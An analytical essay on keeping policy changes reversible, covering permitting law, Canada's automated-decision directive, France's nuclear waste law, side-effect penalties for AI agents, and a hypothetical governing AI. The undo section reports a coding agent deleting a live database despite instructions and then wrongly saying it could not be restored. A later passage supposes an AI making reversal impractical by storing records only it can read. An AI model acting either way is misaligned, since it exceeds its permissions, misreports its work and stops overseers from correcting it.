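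An agency may make an irreversible commitment once it has disclosed it. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. The agency must normally finish its statement within two years, and it must do new research only if that research is essential to the choice and not unreasonably slow or expensive. Detecting the decline in civic ability takes 6.4 years even with a good comparison group, so a statement about the towns could contain only a forecast.

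The reviews may soon become quicker. The House of Representatives passed a bill on federal permits by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026, according to KBFT's *Roll Call* (2026), and two days later it was awaiting the president's signature (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). Supporters blame long reviews for delays to energy and infrastructure projects. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that critics fear shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts will reduce scrutiny of environmental harm.

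Canada sets stricter rules for automated government decisions whose effects are harder to reverse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023 version) requires departments to place each automated system at one of four levels. Effects at Level I are often "reversible and brief", and those at Level IV are often "irreversible and perpetual". At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, but the four levels remain.

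A questionnaire determines the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one question on whether the effects are reversible and another on how long they last. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, these belong to a group of 20 questions that can contribute at most 52 of the 169 risk points. That is 31%, which falls within Level II (26% to 50%), so irreversible effects can't by themselves trigger the rule that a human must decide.

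Good safeguards can also take 15% off a system's score, so one that scores 88% before the deduction ends up at 75%, just inside Level III. A more important instruction for slow harms is that officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If nobody knows whether a system's effects are reversible, it therefore gets the same score as one whose effects are known to be reversible.

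The directive also applies to decisions about individual clients. A permit that the AI issues in the towns would easily pass a reversibility assessment, because an official can revoke it. But the loss of civic ability comes from thousands of such permits, and assessing each one separately would not reveal it.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canadian agencies, including the federal police, have used the assessment, and that the officials in charge of it call it a work in progress. The 2023 directive also required continuity plans for some systems in case they became unavailable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) left this requirement out. The questionnaire still includes a question about whether a non-automated alternative is available,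 which comes closer than the question about reversibility to protecting the means to choose again.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so reversal is the default. Texas has used such clauses since 1977. Most of its state agencies face abolition about every 12 years unless the legislature votes to keep them. The legislature has abolished dozens, though other agencies took over much of their work. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

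A renewal vote is only as useful as the evidence available when it is held. Suppose the towns' handover expires every 12 years unless legislators renew it, and analysts have only the national index. Under the trend formula, they have about a 22% chance of detecting the decline by the first vote and a 92% chance by the second, in year 24, but the last experienced councillors left in year 15. The first vote may even do harm, because legislators who see no significant decline after 12 years will probably take that as reassurance.

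### France's hundred years

France has written reversibility into law for its plan to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016) defined reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to continue building and operating the store in stages or to reconsider earlier choices. The National Assembly adopted the text unchanged in July 2016, as its own version of the *Proposition de loi* (2016) records.

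The law applies this definition by requiring the store to start with a pilot phase and to be reviewed at least every five years. Only a new law can authorise final closure. The operator must be able to retrieve waste packages for at least a hundred years. Pierre-Franck Chevet, then head of the nuclear safety authority, defended this provision by arguing that a technology developed within a century might make the waste harmless, according to *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, an extract from a parliamentary inquiry.

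Participants in the same inquiry often objected that the promised reversibility was doubtful. An earlier amendment in the Assemblée nationale had included the complaint that gradually closing a store turns reversibility into irreversibility. That is fair, but any reversibility requirement with an end date does the same, and the date at least makes the loss of choice explicit. ANCCLI's *La réversibilité et la récupérabilité* (2017), a white paper by the association of local committees that monitor French nuclear sites, distinguishes being able to retrieve packages from reversibility as a whole, and recommends that more than one kind of body take part in the decisions.

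An environmental association challenged the law, but the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023). The council ruled that lawmakers who take measures that could cause serious and lasting environmental damage must respect future generations' freedom to choose. Nobody has yet put waste in the store, so retrieval remains untested at full scale.

The hundred-year retrieval period has little to do with how long a harm would take to show. If the clay works as intended, any leak would take many thousands of years to reach people. The right to retrieve packages protects against early faults and lets the country use better technology, but it will probably have lapsed long before anyone could measure a slow leak at the surface.

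### Agents that avoid closing off options

Computer scientists have tried to make AI systems prefer reversible actions without a list of forbidden ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty for every situation that it made harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*a*, *s*), 0)

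Here *a* is the state after the agent acts, and *b* is the baseline, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. In a world without chance, *R* is *γ*^*N*, where *N* is the smallest number of steps needed and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If the agent cannot reach *s* from *x*, *R* is zero.

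Suppose a town under the AI has three possible arrangements: staying with the AI, a council in its own hall, and a council in rented rooms. Let *γ* be 0.9 a year. If the town keeps its hall, it can have either kind of council within a year, so *R* is 0.9 for both. If it sells the hall, building another takes ten years, and *R* for a council in its own hall drops to 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The other two values don't change. The penalty for selling is (0.9 − 0.35)/3, or about 0.18.

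Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in tiny grid worlds. In one, an agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The penalty made the agent take a longer route. Other worlds showed how much the baseline matters. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent stopped a conveyor belt from delivering sushi to a hungry person, because eating the sushi was irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back, so it broke as it would have without the agent. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both mistakes.

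Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their agent pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = sum over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect from goal *i*, with later reward counting for less, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal. The agent subtracts a multiple of the penalty from its ordinary reward. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it counts gains as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring power. Even with randomly chosen goals, the penalty made the agent cautious in five small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent left its own off-switch alone, although disabling it would have helped with nearly every goal. Later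 in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random goal also reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game with living patterns that an agent can easily destroy.

Both penalties have trouble with effects that appear late. A vase that an agent has just placed on a moving belt is still intact, so a comparison made right after the action shows no damage. The agent can simulate later effects, but it needs a model that includes the harm. And if it discounts the future by 10% a year, a loss 23.4 years away counts for only 8.5% as much as the same loss today.

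The stepwise baseline also doesn't penalize the AI for letting the decline continue, because once the AI runs the towns, civic ability falls by about 0.04% a month whether or not the AI does anything further that month. If the simulation had predicted the whole decline, the AI would have been penalized for it at the handover, but would still have no reason to repair it later. In Krakovna's example, an agent leaves a house knowing that wind through the open door will break a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, so it has no incentive to close the door afterwards.

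A more basic problem for a governing AI is that both formulas protect the agent's own options. An AI that can do everything a council does loses no options when residents forget how to do it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) therefore has agents consider how their actions affect what others can do later. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further and makes people's power to pursue many possible goals the AI's objective. This could give civic ability a value even in a town with perfect services. But the AI would calculate people's power from a model of the world, so the measure would miss any loss the model leaves out.

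### Undo for AI agents

Research has since moved from toy worlds to software agents that change real files and servers. *GoEX* (Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting an agent act before people check the result. Its design includes an undo function for reversible actions and limits on the damage other actions can do. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that repair cloud computing systems. If a repair makes the system worse, the agents undo it and try something else. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many test problems as earlier agents, which suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer.

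An undo function helps only if people know it works. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he did. The opposite mistake, relying on a backup that doesn't work, is more common and more dangerous.

These systems work because software can save an exact copy of its earlier state, and because a failed repair usually shows up within minutes. A town can't save such a copy, and its failed repairs usually take longer to show up. Even in software, some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone exactly, so the agent can only compensate, for example by sending a correction. Most of what a government would do to reverse a reform would also be compensation.

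AI developers have also written rules about irreversible actions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes reversibility among the factors that determine how bad a harm is. It urges special caution about destructive actions during autonomous work, since pausing for human approval is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, requires the company's models to control their side effects and to take particular care when these are hard to reverse.

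Such rules suit harms like a deleted database, where one action does the damage, but no single action causes the towns' loss. An AI might make 120 monthly decisions, each of which an official could cancel the following week, and together they could still leave a country unable to govern its towns. Anthropic's constitution is more useful where it treats giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much bigger step than widening their autonomy, and says that Anthropic wants to avoid that step now wherever possible. Appointing a governing AI that nobody could remove would mean taking that step.

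### Is anything really reversible?

No act can be completely reversed. When a town gets its council back, its residents still remember the AI, and some of them have died. A reversibility requirement therefore has to specify what must be recoverable, and any list will omit things nobody thought of. This is a good reason to preserve a few working councils instead of a list of skills, since a council that still meets every week maintains habits and knowledge that no drafter would have known to include.

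Doing nothing can be irreversible too, because no later decision can bring back people the AI's safer roads would have saved. The US statute allows for this by requiring agencies to analyse the environmental harm of not acting as well. But many urgent reforms are easy to reverse, even though their benefits are permanent. A country can hand ambulance dispatch to the AI and take it back later if it keeps enough trained dispatchers, and the people the AI saved in the meantime stay alive. A government has to weigh the irreversible losses from acting against those from waiting only when a reform is both urgent and hard to undo.

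Reversal can also hurt people who have adapted. Clerks have retrained, builders have planned around permits that arrive in days, and families may have moved to a town for its services. Courts already take such reliance seriously. In 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked the government from ending a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered how those people had built their lives around it. Telling people from the start that a reform is provisional would mean fewer are hurt by its reversal, but it would also discourage the investments that produce some of its benefits. A government could set money aside at the handover to compensate people harmed by a reversal, much as American mining companies must post a bond for land restoration before they dig. However, money alone would not replace experienced councillors if none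 were left.

An AI trying to keep its reforms might preserve the legal right to reverse them but make reversal unbearably difficult. For example, it could keep every council legally in existence but store the records in a form that only the AI can read. Inspectors would find it hard to write rules against every such trick, but they could instead pick a few towns at random each year, reverse the reforms there, and measure how long it takes and what it costs.

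### How long must the right last?

Like the reversal window, a legal right to reverse a change has to last long enough for someone to detect the harm, for parliament to react, and for the change to be undone. A five-year guarantee might expire before then and protect hardly anyone.

The trend formula shows how little. Suppose parliament needs two years to act, so analysts test for the decline two years before the right ends. These are their chances of detecting it:

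| Length of the right | National index only | 100 changed towns compared with 100 unchanged | The same comparison, if the harm has a latency of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 17% | None |
| 10 years | 9% | Over 99% | None |
| 15 years | 26% | Over 99% | 17% |
| 25 years | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With only the national index, a ten-year right would lapse unused in about nine cases out of ten, even though the harm was present throughout. With a comparison group, ten years is long enough to catch this decline, but not one that starts late. Nobody knows the latency of an unknown harm, so no fixed duration covers every harm. A parliament can only decide which harms it wants to be able to catch and choose a duration long enough for those.

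The law could also base the duration on the evidence instead of a fixed number of years. It might keep the handover reversible until an independent office has enough data to detect a decline of 0.5% a year with 90% probability, and then for as long as it would take to pass a law and return the towns. A three-year gap in the surveys would extend the requirement, and better data would shorten it. If the AI made another large change to the same towns, the period would start again.

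### Keeping some councils at work

The towns' experienced councillors will eventually die or move away, however the law is worded, so the right can last longer than 15 years only if somebody keeps practising the councillors' work.

Keeping a full council and staff on standby in all 10,000 towns would cost most of what the AI saves, and people with nothing to decide would lose their skills anyway. The country could instead let 1,000 towns keep their councils and run themselves. If the AI makes local government 10% cheaper, exempting a tenth of the towns would forgo savings of about 1% of the country's local government spending. Residents of those towns would also wait longer for permits, so they should be compensated or the towns should be chosen by a fair lottery.

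The number of working councils determines how quickly the others could return. If each council, including the new ones, trains another every two years, the number doubles every two years, and 1,000 councils could become 10,000 in just under seven years. Starting from the 100 towns in the comparison group would take about 13 years. To be able to recover within a decade, the country has to keep more councils than it needs to detect the harm.

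Working councils would also slow some of the other kinds of entrenchment. If 1,000 towns still issue permits in the old format, banks and builders have a reason to keep accepting it. Young people can see a council at work by visiting the next town. An independent office could also choose some of the 1,000 towns at random and use those as a comparison group.

Giving every town a turn would be fairer but would protect less. Suppose each town goes back to its council for one year in ten. In the earlier figures, 2.5% of civic ability is lost each year, and practice restores 2.5% under a council but only 2% under the AI. One year in ten would raise the average restored to 2.05%, so civic ability would still fall by an average of 0.45% a year, compared with 0.5% under the AI alone. The turns would not keep a population practised, but they would be useful as drills because they would reveal missing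 records and permits that no bank accepts.

Such an arrangement could meet a reversibility requirement for the towns without too much sacrifice, because the country has thousands of them and can leave some unchanged. But a country has only one central bank, one army and one constitution. If it hands one of those to a governing AI, it has no unchanged copy to learn from when it wants to take it back, so it would have to keep people making real decisions inside the institution itself.
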